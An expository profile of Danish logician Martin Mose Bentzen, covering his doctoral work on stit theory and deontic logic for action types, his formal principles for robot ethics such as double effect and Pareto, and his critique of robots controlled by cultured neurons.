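# Martin Mose Bentzen: logician and philosopher at the Technical University of Denmark

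## Who is Martin Mose Bentzen, and what does he teach engineers?

Martin Mose Bentzen is a Danish philosopher and logician. He wrote a doctoral thesis on the logic of obligation and action, became an associate professor at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), and taught philosophy of science and ethics to engineers there. In 2016 he formalized an old ethical principle about harmful side effects and applied it to rescue robots. The same year he and Felix Lindner, a computer scientist who later worked at the University of Freiburg, began HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a project to develop ways for robots and other software to judge whether an action is morally permissible.

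Most of that outline comes from a paragraph on one slide in Bentzen (2017), *Formal Ethics for Social Robots*. The copy in circulation is a repost on a presentation-sharing site. The biography switches from "I" to "he" mid-sentence, so he may have adapted it from a conference programme. His thesis and later papers support the main points, though one date differs from the slide's.

### Deontic logic and machine ethics

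Deontic logic is the formal study of reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. For example, a hospital rule might say that the nurse must record every dose. This differs from the statement that the nurse records every dose, because the rule can be in force even when the nurse forgets half of them. The rule also implies that leaving a dose unrecorded is forbidden and that recording one is allowed.

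A deontic logic sets out which inferences of this sort are valid. In the usual notation, O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. One symbol is enough to define the others:

- F*p* = O¬*p* (a thing is forbidden if it is obligatory that it not happen)
- P*p* = ¬O¬*p* (a thing is permitted if there is no obligation that it not happen)

The symbols get their standard meaning from the logic of necessity and possibility. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every possible world where everyone does as they should, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one such world.

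Inferring "the nurse may record the dose" from "the nurse must record the dose" requires assuming that nobody is ever obliged both to do something and not to do it. A person who has made two promises and can keep only one casts doubt on that assumption. A logician can accept the assumption and say that one of the two obligations was never real, or drop it and lose an inference that people make every day.

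Commands raise a further difficulty. Logicians normally call an inference valid if it cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but a command such as "Record every dose!" is neither true nor false. Yet anyone who hears the command and sees that something is a dose will conclude that they should record it. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out this puzzle in the 1930s, and logicians still call it Jørgensen's dilemma. Bentzen started in this area with his 2004 MA thesis, which he describes on the 2017 slides as a study of the history of deontic logic and the logic of imperatives.

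Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines take moral considerations into account when they choose or assess actions. Near the start of the same slides, Bentzen quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the poor commercial prospects of household robots that "cook the cat for the family dinner". A robot could do this without malfunctioning if it was told to make dinner but not told to spare the cat. A line of code protecting cats would prevent that mistake, but not the next one its programmers failed to foresee. People in machine ethics would like to give the machine a more general way to check any plan against a moral principle before acting on it.

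### Why a logician fits at a technical university

A machine can check a plan against a moral principle only if the principle is in a form that a program can apply, and moral philosophers seldom write in that form. Bentzen (2016) addressed this mismatch in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, an abstract for the Robo-Philosophy conference in Aarhus. He wrote that an ethics for robots has to be technically feasible and rest on principles that are clear and ethically justifiable. Engineers know about technical feasibility and philosophers about ethical principles, and he thought the gap between them was big. He considered closing it the central challenge in robot ethics.

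He proposed building the bridge with formal logic and formal semantics (the mathematical study of what makes sentences true). He argued that a mathematically precise theory is an important step towards a reliable implementation for engineers, and that formalizing an intuition helps philosophers by exposing its assumptions and forcing them to choose the logical properties of the concepts involved. The example of the two promises requires such a choice. A philosopher can write a good essay on promising without deciding whether real obligations ever conflict, but someone programming the robot can't leave the question open, because the program will return some answer when the promises conflict, even if nobody planned it.

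Bentzen credited Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello with a "seminal statement" and an implementation of a similar approach ten years earlier. He offered his own work as "stepping stones", not a complete solution. That modesty is warranted, because a precise principle can still be a bad one. Formal work shows what accepting a principle commits someone to, but whether to accept it remains a question for ethics.

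Bentzen's own biography describes his job at DTU first as teaching philosophy of science and ethics, and mentions robots only from 2016. The reasons above for having logicians work with robots therefore don't show why DTU hired him.

### A doctorate with two dates and two universities

Bentzen did his doctorate in Denmark and the Netherlands. The title page of his thesis, Bentzen (2009), *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, lists the doctoral programme in science studies at Roskilde University and the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), a research institute of the University of Amsterdam. His supervisors were Stig Andur Pedersen at Roskilde and, in Amsterdam, Frank Veltman, a logician known for his work on conditionals and on the meaning of natural language. The thesis extends stit theory, a logic of agency built on the phrase "sees to it that", to cover intentions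 and kinds of action.

In the acknowledgements, Bentzen thanks a colleague for a place to live in Amsterdam and credits his two supervisors with help on different parts of the work. Pedersen gave detailed comments on the technical parts of the second chapter, which is about what an agent ought to do when the outcome also depends on other people. Veltman's criticism was most helpful for the seventh chapter, where Bentzen sets stit theory aside and builds a separate deontic logic for kinds of action.

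He presented the material to logicians and philosophers while he was working on it. In 2008 he spoke at a workshop on decisions, games and logic in Amsterdam and at logic seminars in Roskilde, Amsterdam and Utrecht. In February 2009 he presented one chapter at a workshop for doctoral students in Ghent and parts of another at the annual meeting of the Danish Philosophical Association in Aarhus. He probably began around the end of 2006, since he thanks Pedersen for support over "the last three years". His biography doesn't cover the roughly two years between his MA and then.

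The documents give different dates and universities for Bentzen's thesis. According to the title page, which is dated "Roskilde, December 21, 2009", he submitted it for the degree of Doctor of Philosophy at Roskilde. The Amsterdam repository lists the same work as Bentzen (2010), *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, "Doctoral thesis, University of Amsterdam", number 12 of that year in the ILLC's dissertation series. Bentzen also gave the year as 2010 on his slides.

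Bentzen submitted the thesis ten days before the end of 2009, so the examination and the printing in the series would naturally have fallen in 2010, which explains the different dates. The title page is better evidence for the university than the repository's record, because it dates from the time and states where he was seeking the degree. The repository's staff entered their record in June 2022 and may have given it the label they use for the whole series. A Roskilde doctorate carried out jointly with Amsterdam fits everything except that label. A joint degree would fit the label as well, but the title page doesn't mention one.

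### The post at DTU

By 2017 Bentzen was an associate professor at DTU Management Engineering, now called DTU Management. According to its *About us* page, the department does research where management, technology and economics meet, with particular attention to how technology interacts with industry and citizens. A philosopher of science therefore fits in better there than the word "management" suggests. The department has more than 250 employees and offers bachelor, master and doctoral courses across DTU's study programmes.

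It is unclear when Bentzen joined DTU. He was probably on the staff by 2016, since DTU's research database holds the 2016 conference abstract, and he could have arrived at any time in the six years after his doctorate. The last firm date for his affiliation is January 2018. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives his address as Management Engineering, Technical University of Denmark, Lyngby. It doesn't give his rank, so the latest dated evidence that he was an associate professor is a year older. Whether he still holds the post is unclear, and he may have published since the 2018 paper.

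The same database has an undated article that Bentzen wrote in Danish for a general audience, *Vi lægger livet i robotters hænder*, whose full title means "We put our lives in robots' hands: do we dare?"

### Teaching

On the slides, Bentzen describes his teaching as "philosophy of science and ethics in engineering". Philosophy of science covers questions such as what counts as evidence for a theory and what we can learn from a model about the thing it represents. Ethics in engineering concerns what engineers owe to the people who use, or have to live with, the things they build. There is no record of which of these topics he taught, what his courses were called, what reading he assigned or how he ran a class.

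Bentzen may have taught Theory of Engineering Science, but this is a guess. Jørgensen and Brodersen, two members of his department, wrote about the subject and its place in DTU's core curriculum in *Teaching contextual knowledge in engineering education* (2011). The department was therefore involved in teaching of roughly this kind before the earliest documented date of Bentzen's post.

The evidence about robots in the classroom is not much stronger. One of the 2017 slides contains only the title "Video with Pepper teaching". Pepper is a humanoid robot on wheels, made by the Japanese company SoftBank Robotics, that can recognise faces and estimate a person's mood from expression and tone of voice. It is unclear from the slide what Pepper taught, to whom and where, and whether this happened in one of Bentzen's courses or in a demonstration for the camera.

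According to an undated report by GlobalSpec, an engineering trade outlet, DTU bought two Pepper robots as "teaching assistants". Bentzen was responsible for the one at DTU Management Engineering, and Thomas Bolander for the one at DTU Compute, the department of mathematics and computer science. Bolander said the robots would assist in class and serve as hardware for students to program, for example in the study programme in artificial intelligence and data. Per B. Brockhoff, the head of DTU Compute, also saw uses for them at conferences, VIP visits and events for high schools.

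GlobalSpec reported on what the staff intended to do with the robots they were buying, and Bentzen's stated plan was to study them. He looked forward to "new avenues for studying human interaction with artificial intelligence" and to seeing how the robots would respond around both people and other robots. He may well have taken his Pepper into an ethics class too, where a robot that is supposed to read people's feelings would give students plenty to argue about.

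Another slide, under the heading of ethical dilemmas about autonomous vehicles, contains only a link to a page on Bentzen's own website. The address suggests that the page held polls, so he apparently liked to have people vote on a case before or after he showed them what a formal principle implied about it. It is unknown whether his engineering students voted.

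## What did he contribute to the logic of action and obligation?

In his thesis, Bentzen named two main results: a formal account of responsibility that builds on stit theory, and a deontic logic for kinds of action, which solves two old puzzles about the word "or".

### Choices and outcomes

Stit theory describes an action by the futures it rules out. It has no names for actions such as opening a window. Nuel Belnap and John Horty, two of the philosophers who developed it, pictured time as a tree and a choice as something that cuts off some of the branches. Bentzen left time out. He kept a set of possible outcomes, a set of agents, a set of choices for each agent, and a number for each outcome that stands for its moral or legal value. He also kept two assumptions:

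- An agent's choices divide up the outcomes. Every outcome belongs to exactly one of her choices, and every choice has at least one outcome.
- Agents are independent. Whatever combination of choices they make, at least one outcome fits all of them, so nobody can take away another agent's options.

A combination of choices may still leave several outcomes open, so the theory allows for luck. An agent *sees to it that* φ if φ holds in every outcome that her choice leaves open. This definition has the odd result that everyone sees to it that two and two make four. To avoid this, the stricter, deliberative version also requires φ to be false in at least one possible outcome of the situation.

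The thesis illustrates this with one agent who has four choices and seven possible outcomes:

| Choice | Outcomes it leaves open |
|---|---|
| K1 | o1 (good), o2 (good) |
| K2 | o3 (bad), o4 (good) |
| K3 | o5 (bad) |
| K4 | o6 (worst), o7 (best) |

If she chooses K1, she sees to it that something good happens. This is true in the strict sense too, because a different choice could have led to something else. With K2 she may get the good outcome o4, but she has not seen to it, because the same choice could have led to o3. With K4 she *allows* either the best or the worst to happen, depending on luck.

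Horty uses dominance to determine what she ought to do. One choice dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second, and the reverse is not true. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds in every outcome of every undominated choice. Here K1 dominates K2 and K3, but not K4, which could turn out better. She may therefore play safe with K1 or gamble on K4. Anyone who thinks it wrong to risk the worst outcome for a chance of the best needs a stronger principle than dominance.

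### Obligations that depend on trust

Dominance often doesn't settle what a person ought to do when two people are involved. In one of Bentzen's examples, a criminal is holding a Victim. The Victim can resist or stay passive, and a Hero can help or not. If the Hero helps, the outcome is worth 4 if the Victim resists and 3 if he stays passive. If the Hero doesn't help, it is worth 2 if the Victim stays passive and 1 if he resists, because the criminal then tortures him to death. The Hero ought to help, since helping is better whatever the Victim does. Dominance doesn't settle what the Victim ought to do, because resisting is better only if the Hero helps.

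Bentzen's solution was to delete the dominated choices and evaluate the remaining ones again. If the Victim trusts the Hero not to make a dominated choice, he can ignore the outcomes in which the Hero doesn't help. Resisting is then worth 4 and not resisting 3, so the Victim ought to resist.

Another case needs three rounds. A Doctor must fetch medicine from town, and a Guide has to decide, without talking to her, whether to come and help:

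| | Guide comes | Guide stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor walks | 5 | 4 |
| Doctor takes the boat | 6 | 3 |
| Doctor stays home | 1 | 2 |

At first, the only dominated option is for the Doctor to stay home. Once that option is removed, the Guide does better by coming, whichever way she travels. Once his option of staying home is removed too, taking the boat has a value of 6 and walking has a value of 5. The Doctor therefore ought to take the boat, but only if she trusts the Guide and trusts him to trust her.

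Bentzen proved that further rounds never cancel an obligation from an earlier one, and that the process always stops, because each agent has finitely many choices. But it can stop too early to help. Suppose two friends would both like to meet in town, but each would hate to go alone. Neither has a dominated choice, so neither has an obligation to go, even though it would be best if both went. Bentzen took this as a counterexample to the thesis that what someone ought to do is what it ought to be the case that they do.

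Game theorists already used repeated deletion, and Bentzen listed his adaptation among the thesis's minor results. The new part was treating the numbers as shared moral values and each round as a level of trust. The obligations depend on that trust being justified. A Victim who resists because he wrongly expects help gets the worst outcome on the list.

### Responsibility, guilt and blame

Courts treat a killing differently if the killer meant it, but the stit theory that Bentzen inherited had no place for intentions. He added them by marking some of the outcomes of each choice as the intended ones. An agent intends φ if φ holds in all the intended outcomes of her choice, whether or not any of them comes about. This let him separate several ideas that everyday talk of responsibility runs together:

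- She is *positively responsible* for φ if she sees to it that φ in the strict sense.
- She is *strictly liable* for φ if φ happened and she had a choice that would have ruled it out.
- She is *liable for risking* φ if φ did not happen but could have, given her choice, and she had another choice that would have ruled it out.
- She is *guilty* of φ if she is positively responsible for it, or if she is strictly liable and intended it.
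- She is *guilty of attempting* φ if she is liable for risking it and intended it.

An assassin who shoots at a politician may miss. She can't guarantee the death, so she is never positively responsible for it. But she could have refrained from shooting. She is guilty of the killing if she hits and of attempting it if she misses.

"Guilty" is morally neutral here. Blame also requires that the agent ought to have prevented φ. If she ought to have prevented it but didn't intend it, she deserves blame for neglect. An agent can also deserve praise for an act that isn't a duty. For example, Luke Skywalker's attack on the Death Star is worth 10 if it succeeds and 1 if it kills him, while staying behind is worth 5. Neither choice dominates the other, so he has no duty to fly. But he deserves praise for trying, even if he dies, because success is the best outcome.

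Bentzen recognised a weakness in the account of intention. Whatever holds in all the outcomes of a choice also holds in the intended ones, so the account implies that agents intend everything they make certain. A doctor who gives an injection would therefore intend the pain, and a pilot who bombs a munitions factory next to a school, knowing that both will be destroyed, would intend to destroy the school just as much as a terrorist does.

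In the last chapter Bentzen proposed a remedy that uses kinds of action. For example, a man turns on a light and thereby alerts a prowler outside. The two events happen in exactly the same outcomes, but his action is of the type "turning on the light", and only what corresponds to that type counts as an intended consequence. This gives the right answer because whoever built the model left "alerting the prowler" off the list of types. The theory doesn't explain how to draw up the list, and the case of the two bombers depends on how that is done. Bentzen returned to the difference between means and side effects in his work on robots.

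### Post the letter or burn it

In standard deontic logic, "you must post the letter" is true if you post it in every ideal world. In all those worlds it is also true that you post it or burn it, so you can infer "you must post the letter or burn it". That sounds as though burning it would meet the obligation. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described this paradox in 1941.

Permission has the opposite problem. From "you may have coffee or tea" people conclude that they may have coffee and that they may have tea. Logicians call this a free choice inference, and it isn't valid in standard deontic logic. There, the sentence is true if you have coffee in at least one ideal world, even if tea is forbidden.

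Simply adding the missing inference leads to disaster:

1. You must post the letter.
2. So you must post it or burn it. (Ross's paradox)
3. So you may post it or burn it. (What you must do, you may do.)
4. So you may post it and you may burn it. (Free choice)
5. So you may burn it.

Any obligation would then permit everything. According to Bentzen, logicians usually respond by rejecting step 4. He thought they were protecting their systems at the expense of ordinary language, so he rejected step 2 instead.

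The usual defence of step 2 is that the conclusion is true but a strange thing to say, because it gives less information than the premise. Bentzen replied by imagining an employer who tells an employee that she may work through July. In August he reveals that she was also allowed to take a holiday, and explains that he only wanted to be precise. She would rightly feel cheated. People learn about more of their options from a permission with an "or" in it, so leaving the "or" out hides some of those options from them.

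Other logicians had secured free choice by strengthening permission, so that an action is permitted only if every way of doing it is acceptable. Frank Veltman, one of Bentzen's supervisors, gave him a counterexample. One way of eating a pear is to eat it while killing someone, and because that isn't acceptable, this view implies that nobody may eat a pear.

### Action Type Deontic Logic

The pear example suggests that a permission to do something requires only one acceptable way of doing it. Bentzen built a logic on this idea in *Action Type Deontic Logic* (2014). In this logic, "may" and "must" apply to action types, such as eating a pear. The truth of sentences about what an agent may or must do depends on action tokens, the particular performances available to that agent in one situation. A token can have many types. For example, one walk to the beach may also be exercise and a meeting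 with a friend.

The language starts from basic types T₁, T₂ and so on. If T and S are types, so are −T (not doing T), T ∩ S (doing both at once) and T ⊎ S (doing T or S). Applying the operator "may" or "must" to a type gives a sentence, may[T] or must[T], and the usual connectives join sentences. "If it rains, you must use an umbrella" becomes *p* → must[U]. An operator can't apply to another operator, so the language can't express "you must be permitted to".

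A model contains a non-empty set G of acceptable action tokens and a function V that gives, for each type, the tokens in G that belong to it:

- V(−T) contains the tokens in G that are not in V(T).
- V(T ∩ S) contains the tokens that are in both V(T) and V(S).
- V(T ⊎ S) contains the tokens in either, provided that neither V(T) nor V(S) is empty. If one of them is empty, so is V(T ⊎ S).
- may[T] is true if at least one token in G is in V(T).
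- must[T] is true if every token in G is in V(T).

The condition on "or" changes both inferences. Suppose the acceptable tokens are posting the letter at the corner and posting it at the station. Then must[post] is true. Neither token is an act of burning the letter, so "post or burn" is empty and must[post ⊎ burn] is false, which blocks Ross's paradox. If may[coffee ⊎ tea] is true, there is an acceptable token of each, so you may have either. Someone who must take a taxi or a bus may take either, but doesn't have to take the taxi in particular.

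Comparing three treatments of permission shows how the logic combines the strengths of two older approaches:

| Inference | Should it hold? | Standard deontic logic | Every way acceptable | Bentzen's logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may run, so you may run or eat | No | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| You may run or hide, so you may hide | Yes | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| You may run and hide, so you may run | Yes | Holds | Fails | Holds |
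| You may eat, so you may eat and hit the waiter | No | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Bentzen tested the logic on 17 benchmark cases, and it handles all of them correctly: nine inferences that should hold, six that should not, and two pairs of sentences that should mean the same. He chose the cases himself, relying on his own sense of the language and on discussions with audiences, not a survey. But he didn't tailor them to the finished logic. The same cases are in the thesis, where an earlier version of the logic failed one, and Bentzen changed the logic rather than drop the case. The earlier version could not always derive "you may run or hide" from "you may run and you may hide", because it tied "or" to pairs of tokens.

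He also proved that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a sentence of the logic can be true. A token matters only for which of the types in the sentence it has. A sentence with *n* basic types allows at most 2ⁿ combinations, so checking models with up to 2ⁿ tokens is enough.

The benchmarks leave out some common sentences, and the logic handles at least two kinds badly. "You must not smoke or drink" forbids both. But if only smoking is unacceptable, "smoke or drink" is empty, so must[−(smoke ⊎ drink)] is true even though you may drink. The logic can express the intended meaning as must[−smoke ∩ −drink], but only if the translator has already worked out that the sentence forbids both.

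Free choice also fails when the "or" is inside an "and" statement. Suppose a hotel guest may eat eggs in her room or porridge in the dining room. In the logic, it is then true that she may eat in her room and have eggs or porridge, even though she may not have porridge in her room. Bentzen himself mentioned another gap, which a reviewer had pointed out. Many people would infer "you may hide" from "you may run or you may hide", where "or" joins two whole sentences, but the logic doesn't support that inference.

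### When someone breaks the rule

The set G contains only acceptable actions. If a nurse must record a dose in a model, that model therefore can't represent her failing to record it. The logic also can't express what she ought to do after such a failure, such as report the omission. Bentzen acknowledged this limitation and suggested that bad actions could be added later, but he found it interesting that so much reasoning about norms doesn't need them.

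Nygren's 2016 thesis at Linköping University, *The Possibility of Norm-Violation in Deontic Logics for Action Types*, argues that the logic solves so many puzzles partly because of the assumption that agents always obey. For example, if the model of the letter case also contains an unacceptable burning, "post or burn" is no longer empty. All the acceptable tokens are postings, so must[post ⊎ burn] becomes true and Ross's paradox returns. Free choice also fails, since may[post ⊎ burn] is now true and may[burn] is false.

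Requiring an acceptable token of each alternative would restore all 17 results, but what people have done would then depend on what they were allowed to do. Someone who burned the letter would not have "posted or burned" it, because burning it was forbidden.

Nygren's own repair was a new semantics that generalises Bentzen's models to allow violations while keeping many of the logic's strengths. Nygren also gave the original logic a proof method, which it had lacked. The method uses tableaux, which break a sentence into parts to look for a situation where it is false. Nygren showed that the method proves all and only the valid sentences and always finishes.

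Nygren's doctoral thesis, *Norms and Alternatives* (2022), addresses the same problems. It develops further logics for free choice and a model that represents norms explicitly, including their ranking within a system. Bentzen's logic takes the set of acceptable actions as given and does not represent the rules that make them acceptable.

In *Doing Without Action Types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021) study what agents know how to do. Someone facing a locked safe can dial the right combination, but if she doesn't know which one it is, she lacks the ability in the sense they study. Earlier analyses of this kind of ability relied on action types, and Duijf and colleagues show that stit theory with knowledge added can analyse it without them. This weakens the general case for adding action types to stit theory, but it doesn't affect Bentzen's reason for using them, which was to explain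 "or" in permissions and obligations.

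## Why did he turn to robots, and what views did he state?

Bentzen gave a professional reason for working on robots, but no personal one is on record. He wanted to meet the central challenge in his 2016 abstract by using formal logic to connect engineering and ethics. His thesis already contained part of what he needed, a logic of choices and intentions, but a robot that is about to act also has to work out what its action will cause.

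### Adding causes to choices

Stit theory describes which outcomes a choice rules out, but not how one event leads to another. To describe that, Bentzen used the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who represents causes as a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first directly influences the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. Each event has a rule that determines whether it happens, given the events that point to it.

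Bentzen put the agents' actions at the start of the graph. Once every agent has chosen, the rules determine everything else. He took no position on whether the choices themselves are really open or merely unknown. Something outside the model may even determine them, as a robot's program does.

The graph makes it possible to distinguish an agent who influenced an event from a bystander, and to recognise cases where two people each did enough to bring it about. Before acting, a robot could use such a model to simulate the results of different actions. An investigator could use it afterwards to work out who was causally responsible.

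In the new models, an intention became a set of consequences. The doctor who gives an injection no longer has to intend the pain, because whoever describes the situation can leave the pain out of the set. This solves the thesis's problem, but only by leaving that person to judge what the doctor intends. The models also have less room for luck, since a given combination of actions and circumstances has exactly one result.

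### Three principles and a hacked vehicle

An example in Bentzen's 2017 slides shows how his three principles differ. A hacked autonomous vehicle is heading for four people. An agent can either do nothing or push a small car into the vehicle's path, which will stop it but kill one person.

Under the utilitarian principle, an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total value, so if every life counts equally, the agent should push.

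In the slides, the Pareto principle is to make things as good as possible without making anything worse. This forbids pushing, because one person dies. Economists usually use the name for a looser principle, under which an action is permissible unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Under that principle the agent may push or not push, since each option is worse for somebody.

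Bentzen called his 2016 version of the principle causal because it concerns the effects of the robot's own action. On the slides, one thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Removing an agent's refraining does not by itself add a push, so the refraining does not cause the four deaths. The agent can therefore satisfy even the strict version of the principle by standing by, which many people would find too easy.

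The principle of double effect treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that one foresees but doesn't intend, even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Bentzen's version has five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
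2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The good is weighty enough to justify the harm. On the slides, this means that the consequences of the act have a total value above zero.

Pushing the small car meets the second condition, since the agent intends only to push the car, stop the vehicle and save the four, but it fails the fourth because the vehicle stops only if it smashes the car. If the agent could instead steer the hacked vehicle down a side road where one person is standing, that person's death would do nothing to save the others. Double effect would therefore allow the agent to steer that way, although the strict Pareto principle would still forbid it.

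### Two people and a hole

In a 2016 paper on social robots, written for the same Aarhus conference as the abstract, Bentzen used the principle of double effect to solve a dilemma that the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues had studied with real robots. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the experiment. Small robots standing in for humans moved towards a hole. Another robot could make them turn away by driving towards them, which triggered their built-in collision avoidance. When two of them were heading for the hole, the rescuing robot had to choose which to approach.

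Winfield's robot predicted the result of each available action and gave it a score. The score was a weighted sum of how close the robot would get to its own goal, how close it would come to the "humans", and whether it or they would be in danger. A large enough gain in one term of such a sum can outweigh a loss in any other, so a lot depends on the weights. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a later version on a humanoid robot, whose designers had to code the values carefully to make it choose correctly.

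Bentzen argued that social robots will need principles that go beyond consequentialism, the view that only results matter. With his semantics, a program can determine whether the principle of double effect permits an action by checking whether a certain formula is true.

The conditions fit the case of the hole fairly well. If the robot heads for one person and the other falls, it does not intend the fall, and the fall does not help the rescue. The last condition is harder to meet, because if each life is worth the same, one rescue and one death add up to zero, which is not enough. This problem does not arise in the slides because only the action's direct consequences count, and the second person would have fallen anyway if the robot had done nothing.

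The fourth condition caused trouble when other people used it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that they programmed with Bentzen's conditions. If there is a fire at night, the home should turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Lights use electricity, so the programmers gave "lights on" a value of −1, against +10 for people being safe. But people need the lights on to see their way out. This made the lights a slightly bad means to a good end, so under the fourth condition the home did not evacuate anyone.

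Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues had presented the software, Juno, three years earlier in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). The four of them could not agree on how to handle the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect and allow the evacuation to go ahead.

That fix creates a problem because it also works for the hacked vehicle. The means is now a small car blocking the road, and the death is a further consequence of the crash, so double effect permits the push. It is hard to say when a harm is so close to the means that it counts as part of it, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Bentzen's logic gives a definite answer for any given graph, but somebody has to draw the graph, and a careful engineer could draw the death as either part of the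 means or a further consequence.

### Which principle applies when?

Bentzen proposed a "principled ethical contextualism", in which different principles complement each other and apply in different contexts. The Pareto principle would govern most civilian robots, including autonomous vehicles and many rescue robots. In war, and in disasters where many lives may be at stake, a robot might have to follow a less strict principle, such as double effect or, in very remote cases, simple utilitarianism.

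This has some appeal. Nobody wants a delivery robot that will injure a passer-by whenever the total benefit outweighs the harm, and a rescue robot forbidden to make anyone worse off could be useless after an earthquake. Bentzen discussed how hard it is to find precise criteria for telling the contexts apart.

The difficulty is serious because the choice of context can decide who dies. A rescue robot that pulls one swimmer out of a harbour is presumably in a civilian context, while the same robot in a flooded town is in a disaster. Somewhere between the two, it becomes permissible to let one person come to harm as a side effect of saving others. If his line between the contexts depends on how many people are at risk, then that number helps determine whether one person may be allowed to come to harm, which the Pareto principle was supposed to prevent. The hacked vehicle is just as hard to place,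 since it is in ordinary traffic until the attack and perhaps in a disaster a second later.

Everyday driving also poses a problem for the strict Pareto principle. A car that brakes for a pedestrian makes its passenger slightly worse off by causing a delay. Applying the principle therefore requires defining what counts as making someone worse off, and the starting point for the comparison.

In the 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues attach a guard formula to each part of a robot's ethical rules that belongs to a particular context. When the formula is true, the software updates the rules. Programmers can then use model checking, which goes through all the possible runs of a program, to verify that the rules respect certain key values in every context. This makes the switch between contexts reliable and open to inspection, but it solves only part of the problem. Somebody still has to decide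 when the switch should happen by writing the formula for "this is a disaster", and the robot still has to find out whether that formula is true.

The paper's title page also lists Bentzen at Management Engineering, DTU, which extends the record of his affiliation to 2021.

Some writers would reject the last step to utilitarianism. Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, cite Bentzen for cases where a robot helps one person and harms another. They argue that no calculation of benefits and harms can justify what a robot does in a particular case. In their view, the robot should test whether one would want its action to become a general law, and act only if the result fits a consensus from public debate. That would remove the need to sort situations into contexts, but a general law about rescues would probably need exceptions for disasters, so situations would have to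 be sorted again.

### Robots with living neurons

Bentzen's other robot paper of 2016, *Black boxes on wheels*, came out in March, several months before the Aarhus conference. It examines robots connected to living brain cells and contains no logic. Researchers grow neurons, often from rat embryos, in a thin layer on a grid of tiny electrodes. The cells start to exchange signals after a few days. Software turns readings from a robot's sensors into electrical pulses for the culture, and the culture's activity into commands for the wheels.

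Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, and his colleagues had described this as controlling a robot "with a biological brain". Bentzen thought such descriptions were greatly exaggerated and set out three unsolved problems.

The *coding problem* is that nobody knows how to read the signals of such a culture or write signals that it can use. In the early 1990s, William Bialek and his colleagues reconstructed some of what a blowfly sees from the pulses of a single neuron. One team of robot researchers later ran a simplified version of this method in reverse to feed sensor data to their cultures. The fly experiments showed that pulses can carry such information, but did not establish whether the fly uses it.

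The *embodiment problem* is whether the culture controls the robot at all. Bentzen tried three notions of control, each less demanding than the one before:

- For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. Nobody knows what a neuron culture wants, if it wants anything.
- In neuromechanics, the study of how brains and bodies produce movement, a higher brain centre sends a command and a lower network turns it into the action of muscles. A flat layer of cells has no such division of labour.
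- In control theory, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room because feedback keeps it steady. A robot with a neuron culture meets this standard as a whole, but Bentzen argued that the ordinary software and mechanical parts do the work. He called the culture an "unnecessary appendix" that the robot would do better without.

He considered an even weaker notion of control, in which any cause counts as a controller. But the robot's sensors also affect the culture, so the robot would then control the culture, and perhaps itself.

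His best evidence came from Warwick's group, which reported looking for a fairly repeatable path from stimulus to response and then using it to steer the robot "as we saw fit". If the experimenters choose what each signal means, the robot's movements reveal little about the culture. But Bentzen inferred the appendix remark from how the robots were built, and he did not cite a test in which someone removed the culture and compared the results.

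The *training problem* is how to get the culture to change in a direction researchers want. Reward and punishment seemed impossible, since nobody knew what would reward a culture. That left a much weaker kind of learning, a change in the culture's responses that lasts about an hour or more. Even this was doubtful, because cultures change spontaneously and the changes often vanish between sessions.

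Later work showed that Bentzen was wrong to think that ignorance about preferences rules out this kind of training. In 2022 Brett Kagan and his colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, connected cultures of human and mouse neurons to a simulation of the video game Pong. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The cultures improved within minutes, while control cultures without this feedback did not. The team had a theory about why cells would avoid unpredictable input, but did not first have to find out what the cells liked.

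In 2025 the same group reported that their cultures improved faster than three standard learning algorithms given the same short playing time. That is some evidence that the cells contribute to the performance, though a few lines of ordinary code could play Pong far better than the cultures or the algorithms.

His doubt about lasting change has held up better. In 2026 a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported that small clumps of mouse brain tissue had learned to balance a simulated pole when the training signals depended on their performance. The improvement faded after a 45-minute rest. The coding problem also remains, since the experimenters in both laboratories decided which activity counted as which move.

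Of Bentzen's views, his complaint about overstatement has held up best. Kagan and his colleagues put the word "sentience" in their title, and a group of other scientists objected in the same journal. Bentzen had accused earlier researchers of treating conjectures as established, and warned that this might bring attention and funding in the short run but delay real progress. He did not dismiss their research as "pop science". He pointed out that it came from respectable universities and journals, and listed citation counts while admitting that they are a blunt measure.

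He also rejected Warwick's claim that cultures are ethically better than experiments on live animals. He argued that a drug test needs the whole animal, and that the neurons come from pregnant rats and their fetuses anyway. He added that the culture might also suffer, possibly as much as a live rat or more. If the aim is to spare animals, he wrote, researchers should use robots with ordinary computers.

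Bentzen's point about suffering is in tension with his doubt, elsewhere in the paper, that cultures want anything. He based that doubt partly on their lacking the organisation of a brain, which is equally a reason to doubt that they suffer. He could reply that even a small chance of suffering calls for caution, while a headline about control needs stronger evidence.

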